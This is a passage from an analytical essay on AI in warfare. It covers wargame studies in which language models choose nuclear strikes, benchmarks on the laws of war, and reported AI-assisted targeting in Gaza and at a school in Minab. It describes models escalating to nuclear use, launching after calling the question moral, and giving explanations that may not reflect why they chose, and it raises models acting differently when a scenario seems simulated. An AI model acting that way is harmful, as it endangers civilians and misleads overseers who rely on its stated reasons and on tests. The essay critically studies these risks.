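Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
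|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450) | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) |
| Games won against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The first row counts any action valued at 450 or more, so it includes threats to destroy cities as well as actual strikes.

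In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 18 it threatened a nuclear attack but used only conventional forces. Gemini took this as a habit of bluffing and predicted another conventional attack. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

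The other models were aggressive in different ways. Claude reached the tactical level in 86% of its games and threatened strategic strikes in 64%, but never chose all-out war. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further at nuclear levels. Gemini was less predictable and was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did by the fourth turn of a game in which each side feared a first strike.

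Even when clearly losing, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats usually did not bring restraint either, as opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

### Did the deadline cause the change?

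The four scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the three open-ended ones. According to the prompt for the first-strike scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. According to another prompt, the enemy meant to overthrow each leader's government and "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have reacted to these stories instead of to the deadline.

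Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the deadline matters, because GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across several scenarios. The best evidence for his view comes from a scenario about mining rights, where nobody's survival was at stake but GPT-5.2's highest actions were still between 450 and 725. However, the prompt for that scenario also said that the winner would take everything. Running the same story with and without a deadline would test his view far better than comparing different stories.

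A deadline in these games also differs from the time pressure on Captain Rogers or the Patriot crews. It removed any later chance to recover, so a losing side that kept its restraint was certain to lose, but GPT-5.2 still had as much time to think about each move. The result is therefore evidence of how a model behaves when it is about to lose, but little evidence of how well a model would judge in a hurry.

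Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the simulation's random accidents. The model had chosen a final warning in one game and several nuclear strikes in the other. Payne infers that training gave it a real reluctance to choose all-out war, though he concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training is the cause. A human leader who ordered several nuclear strikes would still be to blame even if an accident turned them into all-out war.

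The samples are also small. The 17% in the table is one game in six, and those six apparently count GPT-5.2's match against itself twice. Claude never chose all-out war in 14 games, counted the same way. If it had a 19% chance of choosing all-out war in each game, it would still avoid it in all 14 about 5% of the time.

The rules may partly explain why none of the models made concessions. A concession usually lost territory, territory decided the winner, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. A person playing to win might also have refused to concede. But a model advising a government would have to detect when the stated goal leaves out something important, and in these games the models' output mostly described nuclear strikes as a means to an end.

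### The same question, five times

Repeating an identical question is a simpler test of reliability. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They then changed the country that the model advised and added sentences to the text, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack.

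The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This happens partly because a language model normally picks each word at random, favoring the more probable ones, and Jensen and colleagues left this randomness on and shuffled the order of the options each time. Engineers can turn the randomness off, which makes a model give the same answer to the same question much more reliably. That would hide the problem more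 than solve it, because a model that is nearly undecided could still change its answer when someone rephrases the question.

If a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it answers a certain prompt, an officer who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that advice, and a tester who asks five times still has a 33% chance of missing it. A demonstration in which the model behaves well is therefore poor evidence of how it will answer next time.

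A model can give consistent answers and still be unsafe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios and most often recommended no escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

The models' advice varied with the country they were advising, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. In a sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But predicting what North Korea would do is different from advising it what to do, and the people who would die in a nuclear war have the same claim to live whichever country is asking. Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot determine which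 differences are appropriate.

They also added sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no detectable effect on the other five models. Alarming language alone had only a small effect on GPT-5.2, the model that changed so much in Payne's games, so the stories in his deadline scenarios probably do not explain the whole change. However, answering a single multiple-choice question is a very different task from playing a long game.

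The multiple-choice format can also distort the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to some questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time with a proposal to cooperate under certain conditions. With only the fixed options, a model that would have given such an answer may have appeared to reject arms control altogether. There is no human comparison, so nobody knows how often five experts would agree about these scenarios, or how often one expert would give the same answer on five different days.

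### Reasoning in English and in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models the same question in four languages. The models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game against Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy Beta, which could not retaliate, and win the game at once. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Alpha was losing in one version, level with Beta in another, and certain to win without launching in a third. Each model played each version 30 times in each language.

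When Alpha had already won, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. In the version where Alpha had already won, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of the English runs, 13% of the Japanese ones, and all of the French and Portuguese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

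A further experiment with Claude Sonnet separated the language of the prompt from the language of reasoning, again with Alpha certain to win:

| Language of the prompt | Launches when told to reason in English | Launches when told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of reasoning clearly mattered more. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Japanese has a prefix for things the atomic bombs irradiated, which people attach to survivors, pianos and trees. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training text, and the Japanese word for "Hiroshima" appeared only once in 8,646 written explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, which could have introduced differences in tone. But translation cannot explain the result in the top row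 of the table, where the prompt was in English both times.

Adding one sentence to the English prompt, an instruction to reason in English, raised the launch rate from 40% of runs to 93%. The sentence contained no moral or strategic information, yet it changed the result almost as much as switching the reasoning to Japanese did. Whether it is right to destroy a defenceless country does not depend on such an instruction, so a reliable adviser would have given the same answer with and without it.

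GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies and seemed to behave differently in each. It was restrained in Payne's open-ended games and recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, but it launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, even when it had already won. These results may be compatible, because Touchent's game was always in its last round, like the end of one of Payne's deadline games, and its rules did not penalize launching. But an army that had run only one of these tests could have approved or rejected GPT-5.2 depending on which one it ran.

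### Do the stated reasons drive the choice?

Moor proposed judging a machine by the justifications it gives for its decisions. This works only if those justifications reflect what produced the decisions.

Payne designed his games to make a model's choice of action more likely to depend on its written reasoning. Each model wrote its assessment first, and the software gave it that text when it made its forecast and when it chose an action. Sometimes the choice did seem to depend on the reasoning. For example, the highest action Claude ever chose matched the limit it had described for itself. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponents were taking advantage of its restraint and then continued as before.

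Touchent counted moral words, such as "genocide" and "civilians", in Claude Sonnet's explanations from the 30 English runs in which Alpha had already won:

| Explanation | Launched | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| With moral words | 1 | 12 |
| Without moral words | 11 | 6 |

The association is strong, but thinking about civilians may not have caused the model's restraint. Something else could have caused both the restraint and the moral explanation that followed. This is a real possibility because the answer format put the chosen action before the explanation, so the model made its choice before writing any reasons, unless it had already reasoned out of sight.

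Recognising a moral problem also did not always stop a model from launching. In one English run where Alpha was losing, Claude Sonnet wrote "The question is moral, not strategic" and then launched.

A better test would alter the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. In a game like Payne's, an experimenter could delete every mention of civilian deaths from a model's assessment before it chose an action. If the choice stayed the same, the deleted sentences probably hadn't affected it. Touchent's instruction to reason in Japanese is a rough version of this test. It did change the decisions, but it altered far more than one reason. Until such tests exist for life-or-death military decisions, investigators should check a model's explanation like any other output rather than treat it as a record of why the model acted.

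### Tests on the laws of war

The law offers limited guidance on whether to start a nuclear war. Other researchers have tested language models on much clearer legal rules. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war between six invented states. A single model controlled all six states in each simulation. In each of 14 turns, every state took three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, divided equally between military targets, civilian targets and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp.

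| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

The six states took 252 actions in a full simulation, so even Llama's rate comes to only about 1.4% of them. But this was the easiest test of distinction, because the list labelled the target a civilian hospital. No model had to recognise a hospital through smoke or decide whether gunmen were using it. A machine that sometimes attacks a building it has been told is a hospital would be dangerous however good its sensors were.

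The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks. These numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, and are very rough but allow comparisons. The average number of expected civilian deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that would not have shown up in a test made up of separate questions.

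The list of actions may have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half the options were strikes, which could make striking seem normal. The study included no human comparison, and its three models are now old.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 136 scenarios in *WARBENCH* from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, and had two legal experts mark the rules that applied to each scenario. The scenarios include human shields, protected cultural sites and military targets next to hospitals. About three-quarters come from civil wars and insurgencies, where it is often hard to tell who is a fighter. The researchers also checked whether models had memorised the historical records, and discarded scenarios that failed the check.

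They score separately how often a model names the legal rules that apply and how often its recommendation obeys them. A model could recite the rule on proportionality and then recommend a disproportionate attack, or obey the rule without mentioning it.

Li and colleagues tested nine models. The leading closed models, which outsiders can use but cannot download, maintained what the researchers call "functional compliance" with the law. Small models designed to run on equipment in the field did far worse, with violation rates approaching 70%. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models by storing each internal number in only four bits.

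This matters because the largest models run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach while the enemy is jamming its communications. The drone would have to rely on a smaller model on board, which may be the kind that breaks the law most often.

In *WARBENCH*, violations fell when the models had to set out their reasoning before recommending an action. This seems to conflict with Touchent's finding that an instruction to reason in English made Claude Sonnet launch more often, but the prompts may explain the difference. The *WARBENCH* scenarios contained the facts that raised a legal problem, so a model could find the problem by reasoning carefully. Touchent's prompt contained only a goal and the rules of a game, and careful reasoning about those leads directly to a launch. If this explanation is right, making a model reason helps most when someone has already included the morally important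 facts in the prompt.

Legal scores also depend on the people who mark the answers. Two experts can easily agree that bombing a refugee camp is unlawful, but they are more likely to disagree about how many deaths would be excessive in an attack on a command post surrounded by human shields. A model's answer could match theirs and still differ from what other lawyers would have decided.

### From simulations to real decisions

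Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The practical worry is that the models will influence the people who do, since armed forces have begun using them for planning. The simulations may reveal less about that use if the models treated them as games.

There is good reason to think that the models sometimes treated the simulated war as only a game. Touchent chose the board-game format because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A person who destroys a country in a board game has done nothing wrong, so a high launch rate in such a game is weak evidence of what a model would recommend if it believed the victims were real.

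However, a real crisis would also reach the model as text. An officer can usually tell whether he is in an exercise from his surroundings, his colleagues and the news, whereas a model's only evidence is the prompt. Military planners also use wargames to prepare for real operations, and may put their questions in the same form that avoids a refusal. A model that is careful only when it classifies a situation as real would need a reliable way to distinguish real situations from simulated ones, and none of these experiments tested for one.

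The systems that armed forces use will have different instructions, classified documents and perhaps further training. Jensen and colleagues point out that such a system may behave differently from the public model it is built on and should be tested separately. The differences could make it safer or more aggressive.

The simulations are better at showing that a model is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable. A model that gives contradictory answers to the same question has that defect outside the game too. Good answers in a game are much weaker evidence of reliability, especially when disastrous failures are rare. If a model makes a disastrous choice once in every 1,000 runs on average, a test of 3,000 runs has about a 5% chance of missing it.

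Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. *WARBENCH* gives some reason to expect that the newer models will follow the law better, since the leading models it tested did much better than the small ones. But stronger models do not seem to be more restrained. In Touchent's English runs with Alpha losing, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, launched 10% of the time, while the larger Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 launched 90% and 97% of the time. An army therefore cannot assume that a stronger model will be more restrained, and would have to repeat the tests whenever it replaced its model.

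### A false alarm to doubt

None of these experiments gives a language model a false nuclear alert like the one Petrov received and measures whether it treats the alert as possibly false, and no other published test appears to do so. *WARBENCH* includes contradictory intelligence reports, but it tests battlefield decisions rather than responses to nuclear warnings.

Payne's first-strike scenario comes closest to Petrov's situation. According to the prompt, a model's intelligence agencies were highly confident that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack. Both sides apparently received the same briefing, so each was warned of an attack that the other had not yet decided to make. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it reduced its level of force. This resembles Petrov's doubt, but the models had little chance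 to show more of it because they had no sensor readings to question, no information about how often the warnings had been wrong, and a prompt stating that success required striking first.

A proper test would present many alerts that differed in the number of missiles, the age of the equipment and whether a second kind of sensor also detected them. In some scenarios, the attack would have to be real. The details would also have to differ from those of 1983, so that a model could not pass by recalling Petrov's story.

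Unlike the escalation scenarios, such a test would have agreed right answers. Its designers could set how often attacks and false alarms occur, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each alert is real, and compare the model's estimate with that probability.

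## When AI proposes the target and a person approves it

Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually answer objections by having a person approve the targets. If this works, the machine doesn't need moral judgement, because an officer supplies it. Reporting from Gaza and Iran gives some idea of how well this has worked, although most of it relies on unnamed officers and officials.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

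The Israeli military has used several such tools in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. *Gaza*, a Human Rights Watch statement, describes three of them. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", is meant to detect when a marked person is at a particular place, often the presumed family home, so the military can strike there.

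Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence said in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* that the Gospel generated targets almost automatically. Arab News reports that analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Several of the seven also said that the army's files on most potential targets, including homes, listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill, so intelligence units had this estimate before a strike.

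In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published a second investigation, based on six intelligence officers who had used AI to choose people to kill. He reported that the Lavender system analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The system had learned which features known militants shared, such as being in a chat group with another militant or often changing phones. Civilians can have these features too, especially when a war keeps driving them from their homes. Commanders had to choose the score above which a person became a target.

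According to Dawn, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks. Abraham's sources said officers had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct, after which the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. Longreads (2024), quoting his report, adds that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had picked someone. They normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man. One officer, whose testimony Ednews repeats, approved dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

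The 10% error rate may understate the share of unlawful targets. The officers checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and a ministry clerk affiliated with it is still a civilian. Location data added another source of error. One of the intelligence sources told +972 that the army sometimes shelled a wide area around a phone signal to save time. Human Rights Watch (2024) asks whether phone data alone are accurate enough for such strikes.

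Two of Abraham's six officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior operative Lavender marked. For a single commander, it sometimes authorised more than 100, according to a copy of his report in the AI Incident Database. The report also describes software that miscounted the civilians in a target's home. A later investigation by *The New York Times* supports the lower figure, reporting in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

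The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that Lavender's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that military directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

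Both accounts could be true, because the directives are evidence of what the army told its analysts to do, while the testimony is evidence of what some of them did in a hurry. Six anonymous officers are a small sample, but they agree on the main points. The military could settle the matter by publishing how long each review took and how many proposals its officers rejected.

Commanders, not Lavender, decided that 15 civilian deaths were acceptable in order to kill a junior fighter, and they could have set the same limit without any AI. But Fortune (2024) reports that the army assessed senior targets thoroughly before the war. Nobody could have done that for 37,000 people in a few weeks. By producing so many names so quickly, the software let the army apply a permissive limit thousands of times.

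### The arithmetic of a 20-second check

Suppose an officer receives 100 proposals a day and spends 20 seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. At a 10% error rate, ten of the proposals are wrong. If the officer checks only that the target is male, they will catch a mistake only when the person is a woman or a girl. If all ten people wrongly proposed as targets are men, the review catches none of the mistakes.

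The army's limit of 15 to 20 civilian deaths per target would allow the ten mistaken strikes to kill 150 to 200 people besides the targets. This is a maximum, not an estimate of how many died. Even one of those deaths would be hard to justify, because killing a man who is not a fighter brings no military advantage to weigh against it.

Spending half an hour on each proposal would take 50 hours a day, which is work for seven officers on eight-hour shifts. At that pace, 100 officers could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 23 working days. Some names would also have needed new surveillance, so the reviews would have taken more work than this. Still, the 20-second reviews seem to have resulted more from a decision about the pace of bombing than from a shortage of staff.

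The army could check the names on Lavender's list before the tracking software reported that anyone had come home. A defender of the quick check could say that a fighter who is at home tonight may be gone tomorrow, but that is a much weaker reason to rush the check of who he is than to act fast once he has been located.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* gives a toll of more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the toll at 175 or more and reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible. The Trump administration had at first blamed Iran.

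The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

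Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools had done in seconds work that once took hours or days. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper did not name the tools. Arab News noted in September that the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in the Minab strike.

Bloomberg then published an investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former US officials, some involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, the school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the military area, and satellite images from the following year showed bright paint and a football field. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database,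 which continued to list the school as a military facility.

The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports other findings from the same investigation. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it used to take, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and no one on the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site.

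How much AI contributed is disputed. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working with old information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

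Three sources told CNN for a July report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources instead describe people who trusted software too much. The two accounts may concern different people or different software. In either case, somebody approved the target without checking whether the database entry for the building was still correct.

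People can make this error without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases did not show where the embassy was. AI may have made such a mistake more likely in Iran by increasing the number of targets. If 1 entry in 200 is out of date, a staff that works through 20 targets a day will come across an outdated entry about every ten days, while a staff that works through 1,000 will come across about five a day. Working faster also leaves less time to discover a faulty entry before someone acts on it.

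The Pentagon has not confirmed Bloomberg's account. In mid-October it said the inquiry was still ongoing, but other officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN council that received the mission's report, saying the council had achieved nothing for human rights.

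### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

Officers in Gaza and Iran at least had the formal power to say no. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, apparently after choosing its final target without a human operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation that made this claim. Ukrainian officials and forensic experts had examined wreckage from the attack and from similar drones, and relied on several findings:

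- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which can run image-recognition software.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

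The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but nobody steers an old-fashioned missile flying to fixed coordinates either. The code is much better evidence that the drone could select a target, because such a missile doesn't need to recognise propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its product. The rest of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have a stake in the story. The reporters photographed the wreckage of a different drone than the one that killed the three people, so the case is strong for this type of drone but a little weaker for that particular one.

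The drone never reached the object it had selected, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear a block of flats, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was bad flying, so even software that recognised tanks perfectly would not have prevented them.

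People had also made an important moral decision before take-off, when they sent an explosive drone towards a petrol station in a city. The drone had no radio link, so no pilot could watch the video and intervene. A pilot who saw the people sheltering might have turned the drone away, as the duty to call off an attack can require, but someone willing to choose that petrol station might equally have carried on.

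Russia and Ukraine both have a military reason to remove the pilot, since an enemy cannot stop a drone by jamming its radio link if it doesn't need one. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told *The New York Times* that Ukraine had tested its own autonomous system in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Human approval requires time and a working connection, and both armies have shown that they will give it up when these are hard to get.

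### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of more than 500 people controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian. They were then shown one of the pictures without its mark and had to remember which it was. A robot gave its own classification, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. They did not know that the robot's classifications were random. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

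Suppose a person is right 70% of the time without help, and gives way in two-thirds of disagreements with an adviser who decides by tossing a coin. The adviser disagrees half of the time. In those cases the person is right only about 43% of the time, which lowers overall accuracy from 70% to about 57%. Holbrook's participants had formed their own opinion before they heard the robot's, so asking officers to judge first would not be enough protection. But the participants were ordinary volunteers relying mostly on a fading memory, and a trained analyst with a file to read might give way less often.

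A larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make an approving officer more trusting but no better at spotting errors.

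Rare mistakes are also harder to notice than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If officers reviewing targets behaved in the same way, a better machine would have a less attentive reviewer:

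| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Caught by the reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (10% error rate) | 84 | 16 |
| 10 (1% error rate) | 7 | 3 |

The accurate machine is still safer, with 3 mistaken strikes instead of 16. But the reviewer prevents far fewer deaths than before, which makes it tempting to remove him. Finding a hammer in a picture is much easier than finding an innocent man in an intelligence file, so the real miss rates would probably be higher.

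### What approval has to include

An officer who approves a target is exercising judgement only if they could have rejected it for a good reason. Finding such a reason takes time, and how much depends on the target. A few seconds may be enough to approve shooting down a missile heading for a ship, but nobody can establish in 20 seconds whether a man named in a database is a fighter, what he was doing last week and who else lives in his building.

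The person approving a target also needs information that doesn't come from the system he is checking. Suppose the system is wrong about 10 proposals in 100, and an officer with a separate source, such as a recent photograph, catches eight of the mistakes. If he relies on the same database as the system, he may miss all ten, however long he looks. The targeting record for the Minab strike listed the site as a military facility, and the planners could have studied it for an hour without finding the error. To find it, they needed the analyst's note from 2019 or a current picture of the football field.

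Software can help with this. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. This is a good use of the technology because it gives the officer something to investigate. But once he is used to these checks, he may treat the lack of a warning as proof that the target is sound. The students in the flight experiments made that mistake when their computer aid gave no alert.

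The officer must also be able to refuse without being punished. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure to produce more targets. Under that pressure, the officer has to argue for each refusal but not for an approval. He will also probably hear about it if he spares a fighter who later kills soldiers. But if he approves the death of a shopkeeper, the army may record the shopkeeper as a militant, and the officer may never learn otherwise.

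Refusing takes practice, which officers rarely get if nearly every proposal they see looks acceptable. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. An army could mix false targets in with the real ones, with a safeguard so that nobody attacks them, and tell officers afterwards which false ones they had approved. This would give officers the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

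Such tests would also quickly show whether an officer was exercising judgement at all. An officer who notices half of the planted errors would miss ten in a row only about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). If he approves all ten, his commander can be fairly sure that he is approving targets without judging them. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little such practice, so their formal control over the launcher was of little use.

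Careful review and good information don't improve the officer's values. A careful, well-informed officer can still apply a rule that allows up to 20 civilian deaths, and he will apply it more accurately than a careless one.

### Who can be blamed

One reason for having a person approve each attack is that somebody then has to answer for it. Robert Sparrow, whose later work on moral authority came up earlier, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with a fully autonomous weapon nobody could. He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. His argument runs as follows:

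1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for wrongful deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrongly. An autonomous system is also meant to make choices that its makers cannot fully predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because he does not control which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.
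5. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

Critics mostly attack the third step. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A commander who releases a weapon that he knows is wrong one time in ten seems no less to blame. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a Human Rights Watch report, objects that the doctrine does not fit, because a machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. This is a fair point about the doctrine, but it matters less when the commander's own decision was reckless, because a person can be responsible for deaths he causes without choosing the victims.

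It is harder to assign blame for errors that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose that engineers tested a weapon thoroughly, a commander used it in the conditions for which they had approved it, and it still killed a family. Simpson and Müller reply to Sparrow that a society can decide how reliable such a weapon must be, as it does for bridges. If the weapon meets a reasonable standard, a rare failure may leave nobody to blame without making its use unjust. But people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the family may have gained nothing from the weapon that killed them. A civilian on the other side could reasonably doubt that this distributes risk fairly, as Simpson and Müller require.

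Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) suggests dividing responsibility among developers, commanders and the politicians who authorise the weapon, according to what each controls. This fits how modern armies work better than searching for one culprit does, but it also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else. According to reports on Minab, some staff relied on Maven to find bad data, Maven's maker says the data were not its responsibility, and the analyst who had noticed the changes recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that AI leaves people responsible for mistakes but may keep them from feeling responsible, which could make them more willing to use force.

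Requiring a person to approve each strike means someone can be held responsible, but that person can end up taking the blame for a system he barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), comparing the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The officer with 20 seconds for each target deserves some blame, because he knew how little he was checking and approved the strikes anyway, but whoever set the pace, the cut-off score and the permitted number of civilian deaths deserves more.

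Sparrow's gap therefore exists, but only when a weapon that people had good reason to trust fails in a way none of them could have expected. None of the cases in Gaza, Minab or Zaporizhzhia clearly meets that condition. According to the reports, officers knew about the 10% error rate, evidence that the building in Minab had become a school had existed for years, and the Russian operators picked the petrol station themselves.

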